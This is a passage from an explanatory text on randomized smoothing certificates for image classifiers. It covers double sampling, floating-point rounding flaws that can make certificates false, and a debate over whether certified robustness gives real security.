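*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gets more information by also running f on noise from a second distribution. The three-region example from the previous section shows why this helps. The regions have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 around x, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 around the attacked input x′, and p = 0.8 was too low for a certificate.

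Now suppose samples from the third region alone show that f returns "cat" on 75% of it. That part contributes 0.15 to p, so the other 0.65 must come from the first two regions. In the worst case, f returns "cat" on all of the first region and half of the second. The probability of "cat" around x′ is then at least 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.45 = 0.7, so the label is safe.

For images, Li and colleagues take the second set of samples from a ball around the input, so these noise vectors are shorter. They prove that if f makes no errors in a ball that contains a fixed share of ordinary Gaussian noise, their method certifies an l2 radius of at least 0.02σ√d in high dimensions. The corresponding l∞ radius, 0.02σ, no longer shrinks as images get larger. The theorem requires a particular smoothing distribution that puts more weight on short noise than a Gaussian does.

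For ImageNet's dimension, 0.02σ√d is about 7.8σ, twice the largest radius the standard method can certify when 100,000 samples all agree. For CIFAR-10 it is only 1.1σ. The theorem also assumes that f makes no errors in the ball, which sampling cannot confirm. The certificate doesn't depend on this assumption, because it uses measured lower bounds for both distributions. In experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the method consistently certified larger radii than the standard one.

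In principle, one extra distribution is enough for an exact certificate. With two classes, if the second distribution covers exactly the inputs that f labels "cat", the two probabilities determine f completely and the certified radius equals the true one. But building that distribution requires already knowing where f returns "cat". *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) studies using several distributions and lists the computational obstacles, which include integrals over thousands of dimensions and numbers too large or small for a computer to handle. Gaussian noise avoids part of the problem by reducing the integrals to two dimensions.

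### Floating-point noise

The smoothing proof assumes that the noisy copies of two nearby inputs overlap heavily. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2023) showed that on a real computer they may hardly overlap at all. When a program adds noise to a pixel value a, it rounds the result, and the rounding leaves traces of a in the last digits. Voráček and Hein use a classifier that checks for these traces by testing whether

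(x − a) + a = x

holds in floating-point arithmetic. With real numbers it always does.

With a = 210/255 and σ = 0.5, all 100,000 noisy copies of a passed the test, which gave a certified radius of 1.26. But only 46% of the noisy copies of 0 passed, so the smoothed classifier gives 0 the other label. Since 0 is 0.82 from a, inside the certified radius, the certificate is false. An unlucky sample did not cause this error.

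The effect is stronger for images because a classifier can test every pixel value. Voráček and Hein estimate that a typical CIFAR-10 image can be changed by at most 2/255 in each value so that a noisy copy of the original has only about a 2 in 10 million chance of also being a possible noisy copy of the changed image. They built a classifier with 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images at l2 radius 3, even though each image has an adversarial example within distance 1. A dishonest company that knew the test images in advance could use such a classifier to pass a certification test.

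Voráček and Hein also give a sound procedure for images stored with a fixed number of brightness levels, and it takes almost no extra time. For the ordinary classifiers they tested, the sound certificates were very similar to the usual ones. Rounding therefore seems to matter mainly when someone exploits it, though they point out that the lack of a counterexample doesn't prove the usual procedure correct.

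Evidence against a smoothing certificate needs similar care, because nobody can compute g's label exactly. When other researchers reported floating-point attacks on smoothing, Voráček and Hein could not reproduce the result and noted that the test appeared to rely on a simple majority vote over noisy copies. To refute a certificate, a researcher has to show with high confidence that g gives different labels to the original and the altered input.

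### Does a certificate make a system secure?

*Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) argues that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". A certificate shows that the label is constant near the input the system received, but not that the label is correct or that nobody has tampered with the input. A classifier that gives every input the same label would be certified on every input. An adversarial example can also have a certificate if it lies far enough inside the region with the wrong label.

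They also argue that certificates can help attackers. Someone who knows that an image has a certified radius of 0.5 can start searching beyond that distance. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. This offers little protection against attackers who have the weights, since they can run the certification procedure themselves.

The objection about certified adversarial examples depends on how far the attacker can move the input. Suppose an attacker can change an image by at most 0.5 in l2 distance, and the system certifies the image it receives at a radius above 0.5. The original image is then inside the certified ball and has the same label, so the attack has not changed the prediction. Zargarbashi and colleagues use certificates this way. The system accepts a prediction if it can certify the received input at the attacker's maximum distance, and otherwise abstains.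 If the attacker can move the image by 0.8, a certificate of radius 0.5 no longer rules out a successful attack.

Cullen and colleagues accept that the label doesn't change when the attacker's changes are within the certified radius, measured in the certified norm. The disagreement is about whether real attackers keep to those limits. Rotating a photograph slightly may change most of its pixels, and an l2 certificate of ordinary size won't cover that. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier g, so a company that certifies g but deploys the base classifier f to save time has no guarantee.

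Because certification permits a 0.1% probability of error, an attacker who can submit the same image thousands of times, with fresh noise each time, may eventually get a false certificate. A system that accepts repeated submissions would need a lower error rate, which requires more samples or smaller certified radii.
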